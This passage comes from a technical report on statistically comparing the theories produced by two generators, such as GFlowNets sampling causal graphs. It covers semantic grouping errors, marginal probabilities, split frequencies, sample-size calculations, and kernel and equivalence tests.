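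Later work has tried to improve both the entropy estimate and the grouping. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that ten samples usually give too low an entropy because they miss some of the possible meanings. To correct this, they adapted a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species from the number seen only once. If four of ten samples each have a meaning no other sample shares, meanings that haven't appeared yet likely account for about 40 per cent of the probability. On biomedical questions, the correction cut the mean squared error of the entropy estimate by more than half for all five models. The basic ecological formula fails when every sample has a different meaning, so in that case they use the degree of entailment between the samples.

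Two other successors that McCabe and colleagues describe, Kernel Language Entropy and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, replace the yes/no judgement of sameness with degrees of similarity. To compare generators this way, one can compute the squared distance with the same subtraction as before, using the average dissimilarity between two samples instead of the rate at which they differ. For the two copies of G1 that word theory A differently, the squared distance is 0.5 if the wordings count as completely different. If their dissimilarity is 0.1, the squared distance falls to 0.05, well below the 0.18 between G1 and G2.

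The result is only as good as the measure of similarity. One common measure, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scores the similarity of "X switches on Y" and "Y switches on X" at 0.5, but that of "X switches on Y" and its paraphrase "Y is activated by X" at only 0.22.

### Wrong splits and wrong merges

Sorting answers into groups can create false differences if the groups are too narrow or hide real ones if they are too broad. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of the first error. A model asked when a television service began sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The procedure put these answers in separate groups because the year doesn't entail the day, so it wrongly counted the model as uncertain. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Several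 answers correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia but added different invented details, and the entropy was close to its maximum. The remedy was to extract the short answer first and group only that.

For theories, extraction should keep the causal claim and its conditions and drop the commentary. Deciding what counts as commentary takes care, because removing a phrase like "at high doses" can make a claim about a drug's safety false, while a date may be irrelevant to a trivia question.

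Counting two wordings of one hypothesis as separate hypotheses distorts a comparison of two generators most when each generator favours a different wording. A difference in style is then measured as a difference in which hypotheses they propose. If both generators use the two wordings in the same proportions, the split leaves the divergence between them unchanged, apart from sampling error.

Loosening the test reduces wrong splits but causes wrong merges. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues treated two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and they did not contradict each other. Applied to theories, this rule would match "X and Y are associated" with "X switches on Y" and with "Y switches on X". Some programs add a transitive step, which puts two texts in one class if both match a third. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for models that answer questions about images, includes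 this step, but it starts from mutual entailment and filters out contradictions. Combining the loose rule with an unfiltered transitive step would put the two opposing causal claims in one class.

Researchers have measured how often these errors occur on short answers:

| Source | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McCabe and colleagues | Answers that a person judged to have one meaning | An entailment model wrongly split 11 per cent of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini split 20 per cent |
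| McCabe and colleagues | Answers with several meanings | Both models agreed with the person on about 85 per cent of pairs |
| *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) | Short factual answers | Cites earlier audits that put the accuracy of grouping by language models at about 94 per cent |
| *Anchor and Check* (2026) | 200 pairs that an entailment model had merged | 8 per cent of the merges were clearly wrong |

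*Anchor and Check* found that grouping answers by entailment made error detection 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate than exact matching of standardised text on two sets of trivia questions. The test used one small entailment model and very short answers, which leave little room for paraphrase. Scientific theories are longer and their differences more technical, so there is no reason to expect entailment grouping to make fewer errors on them.

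Even a modest rate of wrong merges could matter. If a grouping model wrongly groups 8 per cent of the "the drug is safe" samples with "the drug is harmful", a generator that never predicts harm will appear to predict it in up to 8 per cent of its samples. This error could easily hide a real difference between a 0 and a 5 per cent probability of predicting harm.

### Reporting several groupings

No single grouping suits every purpose, so a comparison should report several, from fine to coarse. The next table gives divergences in bits for several groupings of the graphs X→Y→Z, X←Y←Z and X←Y→Z. The faithful generator gives each graph a probability of one third.

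| Grouping | Only X→Y→Z against only X←Y←Z | Faithful against only X→Y→Z | Two faithful generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact graph | 1 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Whether changing Y changes Z | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Markov equivalence class | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row merges some of the classes in the row above, so the divergence cannot rise from one row to the next. The size of a drop shows how much of the difference comes from distinctions that the coarser grouping ignores. In the first column, the whole difference concerns causal direction, which matters to anyone who plans to intervene on Y. A difference that disappears when a program standardises the notation is only stylistic.

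Evaluators should choose how to group theories before they see the results, because with enough freedom to merge and split groups, they could make almost any two generators appear to agree or differ. For safety, at least one grouping should separate theories by their predictions about the actions under consideration, since those are the differences between generators that could lead to harm.

### A grouping model with the same bias

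A language model used to group theories may share the faults of the models that generated them. If all the models were trained on texts that tend to blur correlation and causation, the generators may confuse the two, and the grouping model may hide the confusion by treating causal and correlational statements as the same hypothesis. The reported agreement would then come partly from the shared training data.

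Semantic entropy has a related weakness, since it can't detect an error that a model makes consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that models often pick up from human writing. Semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one only 58 per cent of the time, while classifiers that use the model's internal activations scored between 77 and 92 per cent. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question all reach the same wrong result, but its internal state still shows signs of uncertainty, which grouping by meaning discards.

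Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this risk, because a grouping model that is right 94 per cent of the time could make all its mistakes on statements about harm. A more direct test is to plant pairs of theories whose relation is known, such as a claim and its negation, the two directions of a causal link, or the same effect at a safe and a dangerous dose. People can also inspect a sample of the merges and splits without knowing which generator wrote which text. A second grouping model from a different developer would reveal some errors, but not those that both models learned from the same sources. Theories expressed as equations or graphs can be converted to canonical forms and compared without a trained model, which avoids the problem.

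## Comparing the probabilities that generators give to hypotheses

Even after a program has put every theory into canonical form, there are usually far too many possible theories for samples to repeat. For example, there are 29,281 directed acyclic graphs (causal graphs without loops) on five named variables, about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten and, by Deleu's estimate, about 10⁷² on twenty. If the data rule out all but a billionth of the ten-variable graphs and leave the rest equally probable, about 4.2 billion graphs survive. If two perfect generators then output 1,000 graphs each, there are a million pairs to compare between them, but the expected number of matching pairs is only 0.0002, so counting exact matches is useless here.

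Ten variables allow only 90 arrows, and each arrow appears in an enormous number of graphs. Two generators that never output the same graph can still include the arrow from X to Y equally often, and a modest number of samples is enough to check this.

### Marginal probabilities and their standard errors

The marginal probability of a hypothesis h is the total probability of the theories in which it holds:

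P(h) = Σ P(T), summed over every theory T in which h holds.

Friedman and Koller (2003) explain in *Being Bayesian About Network Structure* why they work with this quantity. A biologist may have measured thousands of genes in only a few hundred experiments. Many graphs then explain the data about equally well, but some arrows may appear in nearly all of these graphs. The data then strongly support those arrows without singling out one graph.

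To estimate a marginal probability, run the generator n times and take the share p of the samples in which h holds. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that share, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

This formula does not include the number of possible theories, so with 1,000 samples the standard error is at most 0.016 whether the graphs have five variables or twenty. The standard error of the difference between two generators' estimated probabilities is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. G1 and G2 give theory A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. With 100 samples from each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.064, and the true difference of 0.30 is nearly five times as large.

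The formula fails for hypotheses that never appear in the samples, because it gives them a standard error of zero. Finding no case in 1,000 samples is still compatible with a probability of up to about 0.3 per cent.

It also assumes that the samples are independent. Samples from a trained GFlowNet are independent, but successive samples from a Markov chain resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. *Bayesian phylogenetic effective sample size through the lens of Monte Carlo error* (2021) investigates how to measure this loss when the samples are evolutionary trees.

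### The procedure

A comparison of two generators has five steps:

1. Write down the hypotheses before looking at any samples, with a rule for deciding whether a theory contains or implies each one.
2. Run both generators many times on the same data and keep every output.
3. For each generator, calculate the share of samples in which each hypothesis holds.
4. Plot one point per hypothesis, with the first generator's share on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis.
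5. Look for points that lie further from the diagonal than sampling error can explain, and read the theories that produced them.

If the generators have the same distribution, every point lies on the diagonal apart from sampling error. With 1,000 samples from each, two standard errors of the difference are 0.045 for a hypothesis with a probability of 0.5, but only 0.009 for one with a probability of 0.01. The band of scatter expected from sampling error is therefore wide in the middle of the plot and narrow at the ends. Among 90 hypotheses, four or five will fall outside the band by chance, and the choice of sample size and threshold has to allow for this. Rare hypotheses crowd into one corner, so a second plot with logarithmic axes helps to distinguish a probability of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent.

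Step 1 needs care when theories cover different subjects. Suppose that one generator discusses the liver in 40 per cent of its theories and another in 80 per cent, and that half of those theories in each case predict liver damage. The marginal probabilities of "the drug damages the liver" are then 0.2 and 0.4, although both generators give it the same probability when they discuss the liver. Scoring each theory as affirming the hypothesis, denying it or leaving it open shows that the generators differ only in how often they discuss the liver.

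For the Predictors of the 2026 design, steps 2 and 3 reduce to asking each Predictor about every hypothesis.

### Independent runs on Bayesian networks

Friedman and Koller made plots of this kind for Bayesian networks. These are directed acyclic graphs in which an arrow represents a direct statistical dependence and can be read as causal only under further assumptions. They generated datasets of 100, 500 and 1,000 cases from Alarm, a standard test network with 37 variables, and sampled graphs with a Markov chain that adds, deletes or reverses one arrow at a time. Some runs started from an empty graph and others from a good graph found by a quick search. They took 50 graphs from each run, 25,000 steps apart.

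The hypotheses were about Markov blankets. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children, and its children's other parents. Once these are known, no other variable helps predict it. For each pair of variables, Friedman and Koller estimated the probability that one belongs to the other's blanket and plotted the estimates from one run against those from another.

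With 500 cases, most estimates were similar in both runs, but several hypotheses had a probability near 0 in one run and near 1 in the other. Fifty independent samples give a standard error of at most 0.07, so chance can't plausibly explain such gaps. Friedman and Koller concluded that each run was stuck in its own neighbourhood of graphs. Gaps this large occurred even between runs that started from the same good graph, although less often.

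On the 100-case dataset, the graphs' scores levelled off at similar values in every run, which researchers often take as a sign that a chain has converged. Yet some hypotheses had probabilities near 0 in one run and near 1 in another. Different runs can therefore find theories with similar scores but different contents.

Their own method gave much more consistent results. It moves between orderings of the variables instead of between graphs, and arrows may run only from earlier variables to later ones. For a fixed ordering, and with a limit on the number of parents, the method can add up the probabilities of all the permitted graphs exactly. Ten variables have about 3.6 million orderings, against 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, and a small change to an ordering changes the score less than a small change to a graph does. Plots of one run against another stayed close to the diagonal at all three dataset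 sizes. On a nine-variable dataset, where they could calculate the exact answer, estimates from 20 to 50 sampled orderings came very close to it.

This method still works when there are too many graphs to enumerate. On measurements of 250 yeast genes, two runs gave very similar probabilities for Markov blankets. The probabilities that a directed path leads from one gene to another differed more between the runs but remained well correlated.

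Friedman and Koller also changed the prior. Squaring it, which penalises complicated graphs more heavily, lowered the probabilities of most hypotheses, and replacing it with a uniform prior raised them. A different prior tends to shift the whole cloud of points to one side of the diagonal, whereas a stuck sampler puts a few points in opposite corners of the plot.

The prior can also differ in ways that are easy to overlook. The method based on orderings gives more prior probability to graphs that fit more orderings. X←Y→Z fits two orderings and X→Y→Z fits only one, so X←Y→Z has twice the prior probability. When the equivalent graphs X→Y→Z, X←Y←Z and X←Y→Z had equal priors, the probability that changing Y changes Z was two thirds. Under the ordering prior, the graphs' probabilities become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the probability that changing Y changes Z rises to three quarters, so two faultless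 samplers using these different priors would differ by about 8 percentage points.

### Groupings of species in evolutionary trees

Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees face the same problem, since the number of possible trees grows very quickly with the number of species. They compare runs by their *splits*, the divisions of the species into two sets made by cutting one branch of a tree. The phylogenetics blogger afmagee sums up the field's experience in *An interpretable single-number summary of split-based convergence* as "splits are easy, trees are hard". When the posterior is spread over enough large trees, two runs that sample it correctly may never produce the same tree, but they should contain each split equally often.

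The usual measure is the standard deviation of split frequencies. For a split with frequency fᵢ in run i and an average frequency f̄ across m runs, afmagee, in *The distribution of the standard deviation of split frequencies*, gives it as

√((1/m) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²).

The standard deviation of split frequencies is the square root of the between-generator variance of a single hypothesis. For two runs, it is half the gap between their frequencies. Averaging it over the splits gives one number for the whole comparison. Users of MrBayes, a popular program for sampling trees, commonly look for an average below 0.01, and sometimes accept up to 0.05 if they care only about the well-supported groupings. With theories A, B and C as the hypotheses, the values for G1 and G2 are 0.15, 0 and 0.15. Their average of 0.10 is above both limits, whereas R̂ for theory A was borderline under its old limit.

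However, the average can hide a serious disagreement. Suppose two runs agree almost perfectly on 199 splits, with a standard deviation of 0.005 on each, but the 200th split appears in every tree from one run and none from the other. Its standard deviation is 0.5, the highest possible for two runs, yet the overall average is only 0.0075, which meets the stricter limit. For this reason, afmagee prefers the maximum to the average, and a plot of many splits to any single number. But the maximum tends to rise with the number of splits, even when the runs have the same distribution.

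A fixed limit also treats common and rare hypotheses unequally. With 100 independent samples from each of two perfect generators, the standard deviation between their estimates averages about 0.028 for a hypothesis with a probability of 50 per cent, which is above the 0.01 limit, and about 0.008 for one with a probability of 2 per cent, which is below it. With unlimited samples, two generators that give a hypothesis probabilities of 0.1 per cent and 2 per cent would have a standard deviation of 0.0095 and pass, despite a twentyfold difference. It is better to judge each gap against its own standard error and then ask whether it matters.

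Agreement on splits also doesn't prove that the runs have found every peak, since they may all have settled on the same one. *Quantifying MCMC exploration of phylogenetic tree space* (2014) describes two important open questions: how often tree posteriors have multiple peaks, and how well chains can move between them.

### GFlowNets against the exact posterior

Researchers can compare a generator's marginal probabilities with the correct ones when the graphs are small enough to enumerate. Deleu did this for DAG-GFlowNet, a generator of causal graphs introduced in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*. He drew 20 random networks of five variables, with five arrows on average, and generated 100 observations from each. For every dataset, he computed the posterior probability of each of the 29,281 possible graphs. He also calculated the exact probability that the trained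 DAG-GFlowNet outputs each graph, by summing over every sequence of added arrows that produces it, so the comparison contains no sampling error.

He compared the generator's probabilities with the exact ones for three kinds of hypothesis: that an arrow runs from one variable to another, that a directed path connects them, and that one is in the other's Markov blanket. The two sets of probabilities correlated strongly for all three kinds.

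Deleu then trained the same kind of generator with several objectives and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each generator and the posterior. The maximum divergence is 0.69 with natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning. On that scale, the divergence between G1 and G2 is 0.067.

| Training objective | Source of training graphs | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
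|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified detailed balance | With exploration | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance | With exploration | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance | Generator's current outputs | 0.022 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Reverse KL | Generator's current outputs | 0.022 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Reverse KL | With exploration | 0.014 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The first two objectives train the generator to make the probabilities along each route match the reward. Reverse KL directly minimises a measure of the distance from the posterior. "With exploration" means the generator also trained on graphs it reached by random choices. A generator that trains only on its current outputs gets little correction for good graphs it rarely produces. Exploration solved this problem for trajectory balance but made reverse KL worse on the larger graphs. Reverse KL has to reweight the explored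 graphs to compensate for how the generator found them.

All five rows have the same target, so the differences come entirely from training. Generators from the second and third rows would disagree substantially on five variables even if neither had a hidden objective. Errors in the arrow probabilities followed the same trend as the divergences over whole graphs, which supports using marginal probabilities when there are too many graphs to enumerate.

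*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* repeated the test with JSP-GFN, a GFlowNet that generates a graph along with the strengths of its arrows. The paper reported the correlation between JSP-GFN's probabilities and the exact ones, and the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of the gap between them.

| Generator | Arrows: correlation | Arrows: error | Markov blankets: correlation | Markov blankets: error |
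|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | 0.998 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.019 |
| VBG | 0.816 | 0.237 | 0.738 | 0.434 |
| BCD Nets | 0.819 | 0.215 | 0.850 | 0.327 |

VBG uses a GFlowNet for the graph and a separate approximation for the strengths, while BCD Nets does not use a GFlowNet. For directed paths, JSP-GFN had a correlation of 0.998 and an error of 0.022.

These figures also show why a high correlation isn't enough. BCD Nets correlated better with the exact probabilities for Markov blankets than for arrows, but its error was 1.5 times as large. A generator that gave every hypothesis half its correct probability would have a correlation of 1. Comparisons between generators should therefore report the gaps between their probabilities. If two generators each have a root-mean-square error of 0.02, the root-mean-square gap between them can't exceed 0.04. This gives a rough idea of how closely well-trained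 generators can agree on problems with five variables, though larger problems may not allow the same accuracy.

Comparing each generator with an accepted theory instead can favor a generator whose samples show little diversity. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* tested seven methods on 853 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells. BCD Nets came closest to the reference graph, needing an average of 18.1 arrow changes to match it, against 22.9 for DAG-GFlowNet. But its graphs had only about 4 arrows, compared with 17 in the reference, and 1,000 samples contained just two different graphs. Deleu points out that a generator that always output the true graph would score perfectly on this measure while representing none of the uncertainty that the data leave.

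### Equal marginals with different risks

As in the earlier example of two gene links, generators can match on the probability of each hypothesis and still differ on combinations, which matters when harm depends on a combination. Suppose a new drug might slow the breakdown of a common medicine (mechanism a), and high levels of that medicine might damage the heart (mechanism b). Taking the two drugs together is harmful only if both mechanisms are real. One generator includes both a and b in half of its theories and neither in the rest. Another includes each in half of its theories, independently of the other.

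| Mechanisms in the theory | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a only | 0 | 0.25 |
| b only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Each mechanism has a marginal probability of 0.5 under both generators, so both points lie on the diagonal. But the probability of harm is 0.5 under the first generator and 0.25 under the second. The Jensen–Shannon divergence over the four combinations is 0.31 bits, more than three times the divergence between G1 and G2.

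The marginal probabilities of a and b do limit how large such a difference can be. The probability that both hold is never more than the smaller of the two, and never less than P(a) + P(b) − 1. If both generators give each mechanism a probability of 0.02, neither can give harm a probability above 0.02. If they give each mechanism 0.9, the probability of harm must lie between 0.8 and 0.9. If they give each 0.5, it can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Agreement on the separate mechanisms is most reassuring when at least one mechanism is very improbable.

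The remedy is to treat "a and b both hold" as a separate hypothesis and estimate its marginal probability in the usual way. Checking every combination quickly becomes laborious, since 90 possible arrows form 4,005 pairs and 117,480 triples. Two generators can also agree on every pair and still differ on triples. Suppose that harm needs three mechanisms. One generator includes each mechanism independently half the time. Another outputs four kinds of theory equally often: one with all three mechanisms, and three that each contain a different single mechanism. Both generators give every mechanism a probability of 0.5 and every pair a probability of 0.25, but the first gives all three together a probability of 0.125 and the second gives them 0.25.

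A classifier trained to tell the generators' outputs apart, like the one behind R∗, may detect such a difference without a list of combinations, but it doesn't by itself identify the combination responsible. An evaluator can use the classifier on one set of samples to find combinations whose probabilities may differ between generators, add them to the list, and estimate their probabilities from a fresh set. Using the same samples for both steps would exaggerate the differences, because some of those found with the classifier will have arisen by chance.

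### Questions about consequences

Researchers already compare directed paths, which are combinations of arrows. "X affects Z through Y" requires the arrows X→Y and Y→Z in the same graph, and their separate probabilities don't determine how often they appear together. Comparing paths can also show agreement that comparing individual arrows misses. If one generator always outputs X→Y→Z and another always outputs X→W→Z, they share no arrows but agree that X affects Z. Someone deciding whether to change X may not need to know whether the effect goes through Y or W.

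Even a path does not determine the size or direction of an effect. Two generators may both be certain that a drug affects blood pressure while one predicts a rise and the other a fall. Nishikawa-Toomey, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes*, developed VBG partly because DAG-GFlowNet averages over the strengths of the arrows and never outputs them, which limits its use for predicting the effects of interventions.

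Deleu's tests on five variables show that two methods can be equally accurate on arrows but differ greatly in their accuracy on strengths. Two versions of a Markov chain method had the same root-mean-square error of 0.357 on the arrows. He then measured how improbable their sampled strengths were under the exact posterior, using the average negative logarithm of the probability density. On this measure, where lower is better, one version scored about 540 and the other about 900,000.

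A more direct approach is to average the sampled theories' answers to a practical question, such as the probability of serious harm from a drug, as in the earlier example. Deleu thinks performance on practical tasks is probably the most reliable way to evaluate a generator. However, two generators with equal scores on a task may still disagree, because they can make different errors of the same overall size.

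Averaging theories' predictions can also hide differences between generators. Suppose that every theory from one generator gives each patient an independent 50 per cent chance of harm, while half of a second generator's theories predict that every patient will be harmed and the other half predict that none will. Both generators give a single patient an average 50 per cent chance of harm, but the probability that two patients are both harmed is 25 per cent under the first generator and 50 per cent under the second. The generators also differ on the value of a trial, because one patient's outcome would show which half of the second generator's theories is wrong but would not help distinguish between the first generator's theories. Plotting the individual theories' predictions alongside their average shows this difference.

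### Choosing the hypotheses

The comparison can only detect differences that affect the probability of a hypothesis on the list. A sensible way to draw up the list is to work backwards from the decisions that the generators will inform. For a drug, the list would include the serious harms it might cause, the combinations of mechanisms that would produce each harm, and the doses and patients for which those combinations would operate. It would also include each mechanism separately, because this helps to explain why generators differ on the probability of harm.

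Comparing generators on numerical summaries is no substitute for comparing them on hypotheses about structure. Lanfear (2016) warns that a run may sample the continuous parameters of an evolutionary model adequately but not the trees. Likewise, two generators of causal graphs could agree on the average number of arrows and the average fit to the data while disagreeing about which variables cause which.

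The list should also include hypotheses that the data leave in real doubt. In Friedman and Koller's experiments, nearly all the Markov blanket probabilities were close to 0 or 1 with 1,000 cases, but most were well away from both with 500. Agreement on hypotheses that the data have settled is little evidence of how the generators handle open questions, and including many of them can make any average gap look small.

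A small gap between two generators' probabilities can matter more than a large one. If a guardrail blocks every action with a risk of harm above 5 per cent, two generators that put the risk at 4 and 6 per cent lead to opposite decisions, but two that put it at 50 and 60 per cent both lead to the action being blocked. Evaluators who know the threshold can ask each generator whether the risk exceeds it, and collect enough samples to determine the answer.

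## How many samples and training runs a comparison needs

The number of samples a comparison needs depends mostly on how small a gap it has to detect. Suppose that two generators give "X switches on Y" probabilities of p₁ and p₂. A test can report a difference that doesn't exist, and by convention evaluators usually limit the chance of this to 5 per cent, which is called the test's level. It can also miss a difference that does exist. Its power is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size, and a common target is 80 per cent. To meet both targets, each generator must supply about

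n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

samples. The test reports a difference when the estimated gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for 80 per cent of the estimates to pass.

| Probabilities under the two generators | Samples per generator |
|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.20 (theory A under G1 and G2) | 36 |
| 0.30 and 0.20 | 290 |
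| 0.03 and 0.01 | 770 |
| 0.003 and 0.001 | 7,800 |
| 0.30 and 0.29 | 33,000 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, a gap one tenth as large needs roughly a hundred times as many samples. Rare hypotheses also need more samples. If both probabilities fall tenfold, their ratio stays the same but the number of samples needed rises about tenfold. Comparing an estimate with a threshold can also take many samples. If a guardrail blocks actions with a risk above 5 per cent, showing that a generator's 6 per cent estimate really exceeds the limit takes about 3,100 samples.

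### Correcting for many hypotheses

At the 5 per cent level, chance alone produces four or five false alarms among the 90 possible arrows of a ten-variable graph. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of hypotheses. With 90 hypotheses, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.45, and telling 0.30 from 0.20 takes 680 samples instead of 290. Testing all 4,005 pairs of arrows takes about 1,000 samples, and testing a million hypotheses about 1,500. Testing many hypotheses is therefore practical, provided that the gaps of interest are not tiny.

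Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. Evaluators who plan to read the theories behind every flagged gap may accept a few false alarms in return for more power, and they can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It uses each hypothesis's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the generators agreed. The procedure sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.05k/m, and flags the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5 per cent of the flagged gaps are false alarms.

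### Comparing whole distributions

A list of hypotheses can leave out the one on which the generators differ. Kernel two-sample tests avoid the list by using a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two theories are. If x and x′ are samples from the first generator and y and y′ are samples from the second, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

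where E denotes an average. It is large when theories from the same generator resemble each other more than theories from different generators do. If k is 1 for identical theories and 0 for all others, this is the squared distance from the earlier example of G1 and G2.

To judge whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce, a program can use the shuffling method described earlier and recalculate the MMD for perhaps 1,000 random splits of the pooled samples. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that this works because the samples are interchangeable if the two distributions are the same.

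The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. For causal graphs, a natural kernel counts the possible arrows that two graphs both include or both omit. The squared MMD is then 2Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², where pᵢ and qᵢ are the generators' marginal probabilities for arrow i. With this kernel, the test combines all the arrows in one number but can't detect differences in how arrows occur together. The squared MMD is zero for the earlier pair of generators, where one always includes both of two links or neither and the other always includes exactly one.

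With other kernels, called characteristic, a test can distinguish any two distributions given enough samples (*Compress Then Test*, 2023), but the number needed may be impractically large. For example, the exact-match kernel is characteristic for a finite set of theories, yet it is useless when the samples contain no repeats.

Classifier two-sample tests use the same kind of classifier as R∗ to learn which features distinguish two sets of samples. For G1 and G2, the best possible accuracy is 65 per cent, and about 70 held-out samples are enough to distinguish this from guessing with 80 per cent power. An accuracy of 51 per cent would take about 15,500 samples.

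Two generators can differ even if a classifier does no better than guessing at telling their outputs apart. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four language models from that of quantized versions, which store the model's weights with fewer bits. They used 10,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts from each version. Accuracy stayed between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent, although in earlier work the same kind of classifier had told unrelated models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. The low accuracy could mean that the quantized models' texts barely differed from the originals' or that the classifiers could not learn the difference.

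Theoretical computer scientists have worked out how many samples a test needs if it must succeed for every possible pair of distributions. Let K be the number of theories and ε the sum of the absolute differences between the generators' probabilities, which is 0.6 for G1 and G2. As Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, report, telling exact equality from a difference of at least ε takes a number of samples that grows as the larger of

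√K/ε² and K^(2/3)/ε^(4/3).

For a fixed ε and many theories, the second term dominates. The number of samples needed is then smaller than the number of theories, but for ten-variable graphs it is still in the trillions. The formula covers the worst case, and a posterior concentrated on a few hundred graphs would need far fewer samples. Comparing marginal probabilities instead avoids the need for so many samples.

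### Testing for differences that matter

All these tests check whether two generators are exactly equal, but two trained networks almost never are, because training stops after a finite time. Even Deleu's most accurate GFlowNets differed slightly from the posterior on five variables. If two generators give a hypothesis probabilities of 0.300 and 0.301, about 3.3 million samples from each will usually reveal the difference, though it would rarely affect a decision. With 300 samples, the same test will usually miss a gap of 0.05. The result therefore depends heavily on how many samples the evaluator draws.

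Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, recommend reversing the usual hypotheses to show that two distributions are close. In an equivalence test, one assumes that the distributions differ by at least some margin δ, and concludes that they are equivalent only if the data contradict this assumption. For a single probability, the usual method is two one-sided tests, one to show that the difference is below δ and the other to show that it is above −δ. To establish a meaningful difference, one instead starts by assuming that the difference is at most δ in either direction.

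| Question | True probabilities | Samples per generator |
|---|---|---|
| Do they differ at all? | 0.30 and 0.20 | 290 |
| Do they differ by more than 0.05? | 0.30 and 0.20 | 920 |
| Do they differ by less than 0.10? | 0.30 and 0.30 | 360 |
| Do they differ by less than 0.10? | 0.30 and 0.25 | 980 |
| Do they differ by less than 0.10? | 0.30 and 0.21 | 23,000 |

Showing that the true gap is within the margin requires an estimate precise enough to resolve the distance between the gap and the margin, rather than between the gap and zero. If the true gap is 0.09 and the margin is 0.10, the estimate must resolve a difference of 0.01.

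The number of samples needed can rise much more when comparing whole distributions. Canonne and colleagues consider a test that must accept pairs that differ by at most ε₁ and reject pairs that differ by at least ε₂. If ε₁ is half of ε₂, the number of samples grows as K/log K instead of K^(2/3).

| Number of theories, K | Exact equality: K^(2/3) | Tolerating small differences: K/log K |
|---|---|---|
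| 1,000 | 100 | 140 |
| 29,281 (graphs on five variables) | 950 | 2,800 |
| 4.2 × 10¹⁸ (graphs on ten variables) | 2.6 × 10¹² | 1 × 10¹⁷ |

The figures leave out constant factors and the effect of ε, so they show only how fast the requirement grows. A tolerant test is harder because many differences, each too small to detect by itself, can add up to a total on either side of the limit. The test has to estimate that total, whereas a test of exact equality only has to find evidence that it isn't zero.

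Liu and Gandy offer equivalence tests based on the MMD that need only samples. One uses a bell-curve approximation and has more power, but when the margin is small it too often treats different distributions as equivalent. The other uses bootstrapping, which resamples the data, to estimate how far each set of samples could lie from the distribution it came from. Under this test, two distributions count as equivalent only if the observed MMD is below the margin by more than both sampling errors together could explain. In their simulations, this test kept the rate of false equivalence results within the intended 5 per cent.

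They also show how to compute the smallest margin that a given number of samples can support with the desired power. For generators, this margin is useful for planning but should not be the safety standard, because having too few samples would then make a large difference acceptable. A margin for MMD is also hard to interpret, since very different distributions can lie within it. Margins on the probabilities of particular hypotheses are easier to connect to decisions. For example, if a guardrail's limit is 5 per cent and a generator's estimate of the risk is 2 per cent, an error of up to 3 percentage points would not change the decision.

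### A GFlowNet that was close but not equal

An experiment in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) shows how a good approximation can fail a test of equality. It used a small neural network that predicts the features of 350 animals. The network has 36 tasks, one for each class of features, and 24 internal units that represent the current task. A mask specifies which units to switch off, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, masks. Each mask was given a probability proportional to the odds that the network still performs the task correctly. Computing these probabilities exactly for all 36 tasks took nearly 100 hours on a graphics processor. The researchers then trained a GFlowNet to sample masks from the same distributions, which took about 1 per cent of the computation.

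For each task, they compared 100,000 masks sampled from the GFlowNet with 100,000 sampled from the exact distribution. They also compared two sets of 100,000 samples from the exact distribution. This second comparison is essential because even two sets of that size from the same distribution over 16.8 million masks can look quite different. They repeated the procedure 200 times to obtain 95 per cent intervals.

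On a graph, the GFlowNet's results were almost indistinguishable from the exact distribution's. But its average usually fell outside the interval for exact samples:

| Measure | Tasks with the GFlowNet's average inside the interval |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 27.8 per cent |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 16.7 per cent |
| Wasserstein distance (the average number of units one would have to switch to turn one distribution into the other) | 8.3 per cent |

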